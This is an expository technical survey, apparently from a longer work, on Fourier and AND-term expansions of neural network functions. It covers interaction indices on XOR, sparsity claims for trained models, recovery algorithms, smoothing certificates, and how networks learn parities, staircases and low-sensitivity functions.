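
The two expansions also link the two kinds of spectrum introduced earlier, one over input bits and the other over masks. Let h be a network's function of n input bits, each +1 or −1, with Fourier expansion h(x) = Σ_T ĥ(T) χ_T(x), where χ_T(x) is the product of the input bits in T. For a fixed input x, the value function f(S) is the average output of h when we keep the bits in S and replace each of the others with a fresh random bit that is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

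Consider what happens to one parity term of h. If S contains all of T, the bits in T are intact and the term still equals χ_T(x). If even one bit of T is random, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and averages to zero. Adding up the terms gives

f(S) = Σ ĥ(T) χ_T(x), over all T ⊆ S

This has the form of an AND expansion, and the AND expansion of a function is unique, so

A(T) = ĥ(T) χ_T(x)

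A parity over input bits thus becomes an AND over masks. Each AND term has the same size for every input, and only its sign depends on x. A network that computes the parity of ten bits, with outputs ±1, has a single AND term of size 1 for every input. Its output is 0 on 1,023 of the 1,024 masks. A researcher who fitted a spectrum to a small random sample of masks would probably conclude that the network ignores its input.

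The identity holds only if removed bits are redrawn uniformly. If each removed bit is instead set to a fixed value, removing a bit flips it only if it differs from that value. A parity over input bits then becomes a parity over the mask entries of the bits that differ from their replacements. The next table shows this for a network that computes the XOR of three bits, now written as 0 and 1, on the input 111.

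| Replacement for a removed bit | AND terms, without the constant | Fourier coefficients, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| random bit | 1/2 for the triple | seven, each of size 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 per bit, −2 per pair, 4 for the triple | −1/2 for the triple |
| 1 | none | none |

All three rows use the same network and input. With random bits the value function is sparse in AND terms, with zeros it is sparse in parity terms, and with ones it is constant.

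Replacing a bit with its mean, 1/2, gives the same result as redrawing it only if the output is linear in each bit when the others are fixed. A network trained only on zeros and ones can output anything when given 1/2 or a mask token. No general formula connects the two spectra for these ablations, so researchers have to measure the mask spectrum directly.

### Pair scores for three-way XOR

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use this XOR function to criticise pairwise interaction scores. They assume three uniformly random bits, a model that computes the XOR exactly, and uniform redrawing, and prove that some indices then give every pair a score of 0 while others give ±1/4.

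Both values follow from the identity. The only nonconstant Fourier term of three-bit XOR is on all three bits, so the only nonconstant AND term is too. Its weight is +1/2 if the XOR of the input is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. The AND term of every pair is zero, so an index that reports these terms gives each pair 0, while an index that distributes larger terms among pairs gives each pair a share of the ±1/2.

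An index's order, the size of the largest subsets it scores, can affect whether it does this. For example, the Shapley-Taylor index reports AND terms unchanged for subsets smaller than its order. It divides each AND term larger than its order equally among that term's subsets of size equal to the order. The k-SII index modifies the Shapley interaction index so that its scores add up to the output. The table gives the score of one pair for an input whose XOR is 1.

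| Index | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shapley | 1/4 | 0 |
| k-SII | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The theorem lists Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shapley among the indices that return zero "at order two". Their pair scores are zero when the index has order 3, but not when it has order 2. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6, because the formula in the paper by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues divides 1/2 among three pairs. Faith-Shapley gives 1/4, which is the correction term from the previous section. A user who asks only for pair scores would therefore get a nonzero score from every index in the table.

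The signs are also a problem, because every nonzero score changes sign when the XOR of the input is 0. Someone who reads a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy would find synergy on half of the inputs and redundancy on the other half, although the network does the same thing on all of them.

Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers per part instead of one per pair. For every set of other parts, they measure how much adding the part reduces the expected loss. The part's uniqueness is the smallest reduction. Its redundancy is the reduction from adding it to the empty set minus the smallest reduction, and its synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from adding it to the empty set. For the XOR of three bits with squared loss, the expected loss is 0 when all three bits are present and 1/2 otherwise, so each bit has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2.

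This comparison changes two things at once, because the pair scores describe the output and the three numbers describe the loss. Applying the Shapley interaction index to the negative loss would give every pair a score of +1/4 on every input, which would remove the problem with the signs. These scores would still not show that three bits are involved, but the full AND expansion or Fourier expansion would.

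The paper's introduction claims that no scalar index can represent uniqueness, redundancy and synergy together. A remark after the theorem is worded more cautiously and describes the result as "not a universal impossibility statement". According to the remark, the failure occurs when every AND term involves three or more parts, and other cases need their own analysis.

The experiment with trained networks is hard to reconcile with the theorem. For XOR, the authors divide the total size of their own scores by the size of a pair score. The theorem implies a ratio of about 2 for the Shapley interaction index (1/2 divided by 1/4), but they report 411, possibly because positive and negative pair scores cancelled when averaged over inputs. They also compared uniform redrawing with drawing replacements from the data, on three synthetic datasets. Synergy changed by 0.105 on average, redundancy by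 0.098 and uniqueness by 0.023. They did not include replacement with zeros in this comparison, although it changes the XOR spectrum completely.

### Do trained networks have few AND terms?

A research group led by Quanshi Zhang has argued in a series of papers that trained networks rely on a small number of AND terms, which the group regards as symbolic concepts. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, counted a term as salient if it was larger than 5 percent of the largest term for the same input, and found only about 20 to 80 salient terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, then gave conditions under which such sparsity must occur. Their value function is the log-odds of the correct answer, relative to its value when everything is masked. The conditions are:

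1. There are no AND terms with more than M parts, where M is less than the total number of parts n.
2. The average output over all masks that keep m parts, written ū(m), never decreases as m grows.
3. Masking does not reduce this average too quickly. For any m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p ū(m), for some positive constant p.

The proof averages over random sets of m parts. Such a set contains a given subset of k parts with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so the average ū(m) depends only on the total weight of the AND terms of each size. The third condition limits ū(m) to at most m^p ū(1). Ren and colleagues derive from this that the total weight of all terms with k parts is of order n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the function.

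Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the total can be small even when there are many terms. The theorem therefore includes the ratio η of the total to the sum of the absolute weights. If R terms have absolute weights of at least τ, the absolute weights sum to at least Rτ, so R is at most the absolute value of the total divided by τ|η|. For fixed τ and η, this bound grows like n^(p+δ), whereas the number of subsets with k parts grows like n^k.

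The weakest point of the argument is that the three conditions do not bound η from below. With strong cancellation, the bound can exceed the number of subsets and become uninformative. The paper treats this as a separate case and notes that the number of terms remains well below the maximum as long as η is not exponentially small. But whether η is exponentially small depends on the same terms that the theorem is supposed to constrain.

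To test the conditions, they took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and chose ten words in each as parts. Ten words give 1,024 subsets, few enough to run every mask. They used the 5 percent cut-off and set M to 9, which excludes only the term with all ten words. The estimates of p were about 0.9 to 1.5.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet condition 2 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
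| Mean number of salient terms in these | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Mean number in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Mean upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

On average, the sentences have few salient terms compared with 1,024, and those that violate the second condition have only somewhat more. The conditions are therefore not necessary for sparsity. But the number of salient terms varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation among the sentences that meet the second condition is 52, almost twice the mean.

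The 5 percent rule alone does not explain these results, since most AND terms would exceed the cut-off if the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers. But the rule can make a function look sparser than it is, because it compares every term with the largest one. For the XOR of ten mask bits, the largest term is 512, so the cut-off is about 26. Only 386 of the 1,023 terms exceed it, and the terms treated as noise include some of magnitude 16, which is 16 times the entire range of the output. Many small terms can also have a large combined effect. A count of salient terms should therefore come with the error from dropping the others.

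The number of AND terms also depends on the ablation. In the XOR example above, the same network on the same input had one, seven or no AND terms, depending on what replaced a removed bit. The paper attributes sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, arguing that a network that must give sensible answers on partly hidden inputs will usually have few interactions. This argument is most plausible when the replacement resembles a kind of missing information that the network has learned to handle.

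Ren and colleagues list several exceptions. Parity violates the monotonicity condition, and random noise in the outputs produces many AND terms. A network that recognises sky if any one of many patches is blue computes a large OR, which also has a huge number of AND terms. They suggest treating such an OR as a single concept and removing it before looking for AND terms. This is reasonable, but it expands the vocabulary of the explanation to fit the function.

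Kang, Erginbas and colleagues test this more directly, because they report R² instead of a count. They studied a tree model for diagnosing breast cancer and two language models, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions, with roughly 20 parts per input. A few thousand AND terms were enough for an R² close to 1. They chose the terms starting with the smallest subsets and fitted the weights by regression. A review of 18 words has 4,048 subsets of up to four words, so a few thousand terms may include nearly all terms of low degree. The result is therefore better evidence of low degree than of sparsity. It also doesn't favour AND terms over parity terms, because all the parity terms up to a given degree would give exactly the same fit.

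Later work still assumes sparsity but does not always use the AND basis. In their 2025 paper on SPEX, Kang and colleagues cite results from Ren's group as support for sparsity, but search for parity terms.

### Recovering AND terms from a few runs

The 2024 paper by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues is mainly about an algorithm that finds the nonzero AND terms without running all 2ⁿ masks. Its simplest version, for K nonzero terms at random positions, works as follows:

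1. Choose a small group of b parts. Run all 2^b ways of keeping or removing them, with every other part kept.
2. Compute the AND expansion of these 2^b outputs. Each result is a sum, called a bin, over all AND terms that contain the same members of the group. With the group {1,2}, for example, one bin adds up all terms that contain part 1 but not part 2.
3. Repeat the runs with one further part removed, for each part in turn. Removing a part deletes the terms that contain it. If a bin holds a single term, its value either stays the same or drops to zero, which shows whether the term contains the removed part. Any other change means that the bin holds several terms.
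4. Repeat all this with other groups of parts. Once a term is known, subtract it from every bin that contains it. This often leaves another bin with a single term, and the process continues until no more terms appear.

The number of runs is proportional to Kn. Group testing reduces it to the order of Kt log n if no term has more than t parts. The technique dates from the screening of soldiers for syphilis, where pooling blood samples could save tests. Here the algorithm removes many parts at once and uses the pattern of changes to work out which parts belong to a term. In simulations with 1,000 parts and 100 terms, it recovered every term from about 10⁻²⁹⁴ percent of all masks.

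The authors also applied the algorithm to the tree model and the two language models. On the diagnosis and sentiment tasks, it reached a higher R² than Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. It had little advantage on the multiple-choice questions, probably because a single sentence of the passage usually contained the answer. They refitted the weights to a random sample of masks before measuring R², so these results do not depend on the accuracy of the algorithm's own weights.

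### Why noise grows in the AND basis

According to the SPEX paper by Kang and colleagues, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, the algorithm fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise. Suppose each recorded output has an independent error with variance σ². A(T) is a signed sum of 2^|T| outputs, so its error has variance 2^|T| σ², as Ren and colleagues also point out. F(T) is an average over all 2ⁿ outputs, so its error has variance σ²/2ⁿ.

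With ten parts, the error variances of the AND terms sum to 3¹⁰σ², or about 59,000σ², while those of the Fourier coefficients sum to σ². The Fourier total follows from Parseval's identity, which does not apply to AND terms because AND functions are not orthogonal under uniform masks.

A fair comparison must also consider the size of the signal, because the Fourier coefficients of an AND are small. If f is an AND on k of the n parts, its AND term is 1 with a standard error of 2^(k/2)σ, while its Fourier coefficient on the same k parts is 2^−k with a standard error of σ/2^(n/2). The Fourier coefficient's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 2^((n−k)/2) times higher, because it averages over the other parts and the AND term does not. For a pair among ten parts, this is a factor of 16. For the term with all ten parts, the factor is 1, because both formulas then use all the outputs.

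The earlier paper proves that a version of the algorithm tolerates noise of constant variance added to the values in the bins. Independent errors in the network's outputs would produce noise in those values whose variance doubles with every additional group member in a bin, so the guarantee does not cover the case that SPEX was designed to avoid.

### Random flips and random deletions

Each basis suits a different kind of random disturbance. Under the redrawing that defines noise stability, a parity term on T survives only if none of its entries is redrawn, which has probability ρ^|T|. The average output is therefore

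Σ ρ^|T| F(T) χ_T(m)

Now suppose instead that each kept part survives with probability p, and that removed parts stay removed. An AND term on T counts only if all of its parts survive, so the average output becomes

Σ p^|T| A(T), over all T ⊆ S

Random flips thus shrink parity terms according to their degree, and random deletions do the same to AND terms. Deletion can also turn a parity term partly into parity terms on smaller subsets, just as flips turn an AND term partly into smaller AND terms. If removed input bits are redrawn uniformly, the identity above makes the two formulas agree, so deleting parts with survival probability p multiplies each parity over input bits by p^|T|.

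Random deletion can make a classifier stable. Let f be the probability that a network assigns to a class, and let the smoothed classifier return the average of f over random deletions in which each part survives independently with probability p. Adding r parts to a mask affects this average only through the deletions in which at least one of the new parts survives, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed output changes by at most 1 − (1 − p)^r. The same bound holds for removing r parts, and neither case requires any assumption about the network.

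Suppose the smoothed classifier gives a class a score of 0.9 and the decision changes at 0.5. With p = 0.1, adding any four parts changes the score by at most 0.35, so the decision cannot change. With five parts, the bound rises to 0.41, which is more than the 0.4 gap, so the guarantee no longer holds. With p = 0.9, a single part could change the score by 0.9, so there is no guarantee even for one part.

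The AND expansion shows how much the stronger guarantee weakens interactions among parts. At p = 0.1, an AND term on five parts keeps only 0.001 percent of its weight, and a pair term keeps 1 percent. The smoothed classifier is stable largely because it can no longer respond to combinations of parts. At p = 0.9, the five-part term keeps 59 percent. The worst-case bound is useless there, but it does not take the function's actual terms into account. If f is a single AND on five parts, removing one of them changes the smoothed output by p⁵, which is 0.03 at p = 0.5, while the worst-case bound is 0.5. Milder smoothing can therefore be enough when a network's sensitivity comes from large AND terms, although proving this for a real network would require bounds on those terms.

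## Which parity terms fully connected networks learn, and in what order

Fourier analysis can also describe the order in which a network learns the parity terms of its target function. Most of this work studies fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, trained on strings of n random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The spectrum is over these input bits rather than masks, and the parity function χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. In very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, the speed of learning a term depends only on its degree. In networks whose weights move further, the speed also depends on which terms the network has already learned.

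### Wide networks near their initial weights

A very wide network can fit its training data through tiny changes to many weights. Its output is then almost linear in these changes:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

A training step on input y changes the network's output f on input x by an amount that depends on the neural tangent kernel, K(x,y) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(y; θ₀), where θ₀ is the initial weights and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights.

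As the width grows, K approaches a fixed function of the two inputs. The initial weights w of a first-layer neuron are independent Gaussians, so w·x and w·y are jointly Gaussian, and their distribution depends only on the Euclidean norms of x and y and on their inner product. The same argument applies to each later layer. Since every string of n ±1s has norm √n, only the inner product matters, and K(x,y) = Φ(x·y/n) for some function Φ.

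Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, prove that the eigenfunctions of such a kernel are the parity functions. To see why, let z be the string with z_i = x_i y_i. Then x·y/n is the average of the bits of z, written z̄, and χ_S(y) = χ_S(x) χ_S(z). For a fixed x, a uniformly random y makes z uniformly random too, so

E_y[K(x,y) χ_S(y)] = χ_S(x) · E_z[Φ(z̄) χ_S(z)]

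The kernel thus only multiplies χ_S by a number, its eigenvalue. Because z̄ is symmetric in the bits, the eigenvalue is the same for all sets S of k bits, and we call it μ_k.

For example, if Φ(c) = (1 + c)², expanding (1 + z̄)² and using z_i² = 1 gives μ₀ = 1 + 1/n, μ₁ = 2/n, μ₂ = 2/n², and μ_k = 0 for k > 2. For ten bits, the three nonzero values are 1.1, 0.2 and 0.02.

The eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each term. With squared loss, unlimited data and learning rate α, every step multiplies the error in the coefficient of χ_S by 1 − 2αμ_k. A pair term in the example therefore takes about ten times as many steps as a single bit. Yang and Salman show that, for large n, μ_k is approximately the k-th derivative of Φ at zero divided by n^k. Unless this derivative is zero, each extra bit in a term multiplies the training time by roughly n.

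### Exceptions to the low-degree preference

For any fixed n, Yang and Salman prove only that μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ ⋯ and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ ⋯. The even and odd degrees form separate sequences because a power z̄^j contains only parities of degree j, j − 2, j − 4 and so on.

A network with the S-shaped activation function erf and no bias terms has μ_k = 0 for every even k, so it favours a triple over a pair. With 32 layers and large initial weights, all its odd eigenvalues are equal, so it favours no odd degree over another. Yang and Salman also drew 10,000 random networks with seven input bits and rounded their outputs to ±1. With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, one function came up more than 10 percent of the time, while with erf and large weights, no function came up more than once.

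The number of terms of each degree also matters. In the ten-bit example, the ten single-bit eigenvalues add up to 2, while the constant's eigenvalue is 1.1, so a random function drawn with this kernel gets more of its mean square from single bits than from the constant. Yang and Salman use each degree's share of the total mean square as a rough guide to how well a network learns terms of that degree. In experiments with 128 bits, a larger share usually went with a lower validation loss, though the relationship was loose. Deeper networks did better on higher-degree targets, up to an optimal depth.

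The theorem also depends on how the bits are coded. When they are coded as zeros and ones, input vectors differ in Euclidean length and their inner product counts only the positions where both inputs have a one, so the parity functions are no longer exact eigenfunctions. Gorji and colleagues cite the theorem for zero-one inputs, where it can motivate their experiments but does not prove what they should find.

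### Measuring the bias during training

Gorji and colleagues built each target function on ten bits by adding five parity terms with equal coefficients, one of each degree from 1 to 5. They trained a five-layer network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs and computed its full spectrum after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They did 125 runs, using five targets, five training sets per target and five random seeds per training set.

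On average, the network learned the low-degree terms first and never learned the high-degree ones. It also learned terms of degree 2 and 3 that the target does not contain. The error at these degrees fell, then rose, while the sum of squared coefficients kept growing. Since 200 outputs cannot determine 1,024 coefficients, many functions fit the training data perfectly, and the network's bias led it to one with too many low-degree terms.

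One remedy is to add a multiple of Σ|F(T)| to the loss. This penalty weights all degrees equally but favours sparse spectra. One term of size 1 has about the same sum of squares as ten terms of size 0.32, but the sum of absolute values is 1 for the single term and 3.2 for the ten. In the ten-bit experiment, the penalty enabled the network to learn all five terms. But computing it requires the network's outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs at every training step, which is impractical beyond about 20 bits.

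Gorji and colleagues' method, HashWH, approximates the penalty as follows:

1. Draw b random strings of n zeros and ones, where b is much smaller than n.
2. Run the network on all 2^b combinations of these strings, adding bits modulo 2.
3. Apply the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which converts outputs into Fourier coefficients, to these 2^b outputs. Each result is a bucket containing the sum of many coefficients of the full function.
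4. Add the absolute values of the buckets to the loss, and draw new strings for the next step.

With n = 3 and the strings 101 and 011, the network runs on 000, 101, 011 and 110. The third bit is always the XOR of the first two, so the parity of bit 3 equals the parity of bits 1 and 2 on all four inputs. These two parities share a bucket, and the transform can recover only the sum of their coefficients. Two large coefficients with opposite signs could cancel in a bucket and avoid the penalty, but they rarely share a bucket again when new strings are drawn. With 25 important terms and b = 10, the chance that a given term shares a bucket with another important one is at most 24/1,024, or about 2 percent, per step.

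The tests of HashWH used targets with 25, 50 and 100 bits, each with 25 random terms of degree 5 or less, and training sets of 625 to 20,000 examples. HashWH had a higher test R² than the standard network at every combination of input length and training set size. It also outperformed EN-S, an earlier method that approximates the spectrum once per epoch, and reached the same R² in a small fraction of the time.

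On three protein datasets and one dataset of graphics processor settings, with 13 to 236 bits, HashWH did better than the standard network and tree models in nearly all cases. The gains were sometimes smaller than on the synthetic targets. For one of the proteins, Entacmaea, measurements exist for all 8,192 combinations of 13 bits, so its spectrum is known exactly. Among the 100 largest coefficients, the sum of squares splits as follows:

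| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14.2% | 76.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Degrees 1 and 2 account for 90 percent here, so a preference for low degrees is a reasonable guess. But when Gorji and colleagues deleted terms from a sparse function they had fitted to this dataset, removing those with the smallest coefficients first lowered the test R² less than removing those with the highest degrees first. Parseval's identity predicts this result for uniform data. The low-degree bias is therefore harmful mainly when it suppresses a large high-degree term or adds many small incorrect terms to the spectrum.

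### The gradient gap for a hidden parity

The kernel approximation fails when the first-layer weights change enough to single out particular input bits. The standard test of this ability is the sparse parity problem, whose target is χ_S for an unknown set S of k bits. Every other parity has zero correlation with the target, so a guess at S that gets all but one of the bits right predicts the target no better than chance.

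Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain how gradient descent can nevertheless find S. Consider one neuron with output σ(w·x) and the loss −χ_S(x) σ(w·x), which rewards agreement with the target. The average gradient with respect to w_i is

−E[χ_S(x) x_i σ′(w·x)]

If i is in S, then χ_S(x) x_i is the parity of the other k − 1 bits of S, because x_i² = 1. Otherwise it is the parity of k + 1 bits, the bits of S and bit i. The gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient of σ′(w·x), apart from the minus sign. Its degree is k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for irrelevant ones.

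For a ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1, σ′(w·x) is 1 if most bits are +1 and 0 if most are −1. The coefficients of this majority function are known exactly, and the table gives their sizes for n = 101. It includes only even k because the coefficients of degree 2, 4 and so on are zero. The last row shows how many random examples are needed to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the gradient on a relevant bit.

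| | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on a relevant bit | 0.040 | 0.00040 |
| Gradient on an irrelevant bit | 0.00040 | 0.000012 |
| Examples needed | about 5,000 | about 50 million |

The first gradient's entries for relevant and irrelevant bits differ by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding S from that gradient takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

Barak and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with a particular ±1 initialisation, an even k and a width of order 2^k k log(k/ε), where ε is the target loss. The theorem requires batches of order n^k log(n/ε) examples, which are large enough to reveal S in a single step. In experiments with up to 30 bits and k from 2 to 4, networks also learned parities with batches as small as one example. For each of 15 configurations, at least 20 percent of runs at some learning rate succeeded within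 100,000 steps. The theorem does not cover these small batches, because their gradients are too noisy to show the gap in a single step.

A random search through all subsets would also take about n^k tries, so training times alone do not show that networks use the gap. But random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, and none of a million training runs did. The largest change in any weight also grew steadily while the loss stayed flat. Barak and colleagues also found that the gap tended to widen during training, which their theory does not explain.

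A simplified network shows why the loss can fall suddenly. It multiplies k linear functions, each of a separate block of bits containing one relevant bit. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all of them equal u, then du/dt = u^(k−1). For k = 3, u takes 90 percent of the time to divergence to grow tenfold. During the plateau, the Fourier coefficient of the network's output at S would be almost zero, even though the relevant weights were already growing.

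*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) examines a trade-off between precision and width. It proves that the gradient of a single neuron can identify any parity on k bits if the gradient's error is less than half the gap. A network with about n^(k−1) neurons can identify any such parity at a fixed precision, because it has enough neurons to use a few for each set of k − 1 bits.

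### Staircase functions

A high-degree term can be much easier to learn when the target also contains terms on subsets of its variables. One such target is the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. It has the same degree as x₁x₂x₃ alone, and any kernel method needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either target if it must work for every choice of three inputs out of n.

Suppose the initial weights are of order 1/√n, and let h = σ′(w·x). If x₁x₂x₃ is the whole target, the gradient on w₁ is proportional to the coefficient of h on {2,3}. This is roughly w₂w₃ times a constant, so it is of order 1/n. The gradients on w₂ and w₃ are equally small, and all three weights must grow from them together.

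With the staircase, the term x₁ contributes E[h] to the gradient on w₁, which does not shrink with n. Once w₁ has grown, h has a sizeable coefficient on {1}. The term x₁x₂ contributes this coefficient to the gradient on w₂, so w₂ grows next. Then h has a sizeable coefficient on {1,2}, and the term x₁x₂x₃ makes w₃ grow in the same way.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) characterises the functions that networks can learn in this way. A function has the merged-staircase property if its nonzero Fourier terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that is not in any earlier term. The staircase has this property, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The single term x₁x₂x₃ does not, because it introduces three bits at once.

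Their theorem assumes:

- a fixed target function of a few bits hidden among n uniform random bits,
- a wide two-layer network whose output is the average over its neurons, with a smooth activation and small random initial weights,
- gradient descent with squared loss that uses each training example only once.

A number of examples proportional to n can make the test error arbitrarily small only if the target has the merged-staircase property. The property is sufficient for almost every choice of the nonzero coefficients. The exceptions are symmetric functions such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping bits 1 and 2 together with bits 3 and 4 leaves this function unchanged, so in the limit of large n the network gives bits 1 and 2 equal weights. It then cannot learn x₁x₃ without also learning x₂x₃, which the target doesn't contain. Simple staircases like the one above have no such exceptions.

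The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ shows how the property can fail. After the network learns x₁, the gradient on w₂ is proportional to w₃, and the gradient on w₃ is proportional to w₂. In the limit of large n, both weights start at zero and stay there. In a finite network, they start near 1/√n and make each other grow exponentially, so they reach a useful size in time proportional to log n. The function narrowly fails the theorem's criterion, but learning it takes only slightly longer.

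### Leap complexity

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extends the idea to functions without the property. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4.

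They conjecture that a fully connected network needs about n^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, when each step uses one new example. The conjecture again assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of bits, and it excludes a negligible set of coefficients.

| Target | Leap | Examples for a kernel method | Steps for a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | at least order n³ | order n |
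| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | at least order n³ | order n, with logarithmic factors |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | at least order n³ | order n², with logarithmic factors |

The last two step counts are conjectures. Abbe and colleagues prove the upper bound only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with the network's two layers trained one after the other and the size of the weights limited. For random bits, they prove that any method that learns from noisy averages of the target multiplied by chosen functions needs at least order n^leap queries. This lower bound covers gradient descent with noisy average gradients but not training on one example at a time. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes the step count for parities as a conjecture, and notes that revealing one bit of a degree-3 parity reduces it to a degree-2 problem, much as a lower term of a staircase does.

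In a simulation with 100 bits and 300 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on four nested terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. It learned them one after another, with long plateaus in between. A network can also learn a higher-degree term before a lower-degree one. Suppose a target contains the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the separate term x₅x₆x₇. By the leap argument, the network should learn the degree-4 term after about n steps and x₅x₆x₇ only after about n². A kernel whose eigenvalues fall with degree would learn x₅x₆x₇ first.

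These times assume a fresh example at every step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about n^max(leap/2, 1). For x₁x₂x₃, that would be about n^1.5 instead of n².

### Beyond uniform random bits

The theorems about staircases and hidden parities apply to small, mostly two-layer networks trained on uniform random bits or sometimes Gaussian inputs. They do not show that transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity, or that large interactions among prompt words come with large interactions among subsets of those words.

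The assumption of uniform bits matters especially. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that if each bit has its own randomly chosen bias, layer-by-layer training can learn any function of k bits from about n² examples, whatever its leap. When bits are biased, a parity correlates with its individual bits. For example, if three bits each have mean 0.5, the covariance of x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ is 0.25 · 0.75, or about 0.19, compared with zero for uniform bits. As the biases shrink, the number of examples needed rises back to that for uniform bits. For any fixed set of biases, some functions still need more than n² examples.

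Redundant inputs can help too. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the target is the parity of three hidden bits, and the network's inputs include many noisy copies of them. The number of examples needed stayed almost constant as the number of inputs grew. The same was true when networks predicted cell types from the activity of 200 or more genes. An extra input in this setting is often another measurement of a relevant bit, whereas with uniform bits it only adds to the candidates among which the relevant bits must be found.

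*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) studies how the error on sparse parities drops once the training set is large enough. Its basic model predicted roughly where the drop begins but made it too gradual. Adding a parameter for each input's relevance reproduced both the position and the sharpness of the drop, which supports the view that selecting the right bits is the main difficulty. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a broader family of hierarchical staircase functions, which includes merged staircases on a fixed number of bits.

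*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found a comparable order of learning for natural images, using ordinary Fourier analysis, which splits an image into waves. Simple networks first used the strengths of the waves, which reflect correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later used their positions, which encode edges and correlations among larger groups of pixels.

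## Why transformers favour functions of low sensitivity

A transformer with hand-chosen weights can compute the parity of a long bit string, but training rarely finds such weights. The leading explanation uses average sensitivity, which for a function with outputs ±1 is the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. As in the previous section, the inputs are strings of n uniformly random bits, each +1 or −1, and PARITY is the product of the bits.

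*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) reviews the hand-built transformers that compute PARITY. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that a simplified transformer, in which each attention head reads only one position, cannot compute PARITY for every input length. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer that can. It uses ordinary softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, but its positional encoding (the signal that marks each bit's position) depends on the length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues present a four-layer transformer that avoids this dependence and several other impractical features.

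They also prove that one layer is not enough to compute PARITY. In a one-layer transformer, each head outputs ratios of degree-1 polynomials in the input bits. The final answer therefore depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree, however long the input is. A known theorem limits the average sensitivity of one such inequality to √n, up to logarithmic factors. Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes whether at least one inequality holds, so the same limit applies to the whole network. PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, which exceeds this limit. Deeper transformers can compute PARITY, so the question for them is why training doesn't find those solutions.

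### Four test functions

Hahn and Rofin illustrate their theory with PARITY and the three other functions from the first section. A function's sensitivity at a single input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. If the output is not ±1, sensitivity is instead found by halving the change in output from each flip, squaring it, and summing over all the bits.

| Function | Output | Average sensitivity | With 101 bits | Share of inputs with sensitivity 0 |
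|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | product of the bits | n | 101 | none |
| MAJORITY | the more common bit | about 0.8√n | 8.0 | 84% |
| FIRST | the first bit | 1 | 1 | none |
| MEAN | average of the bits | 1/n | 0.01 | none |

With 101 bits, a single flip can change the output of MAJORITY only if the bits are split 51 to 50. About 16 percent of strings are split this way, and in each of them, flipping any one of the 51 bits in the majority changes the output.

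### Early experiments

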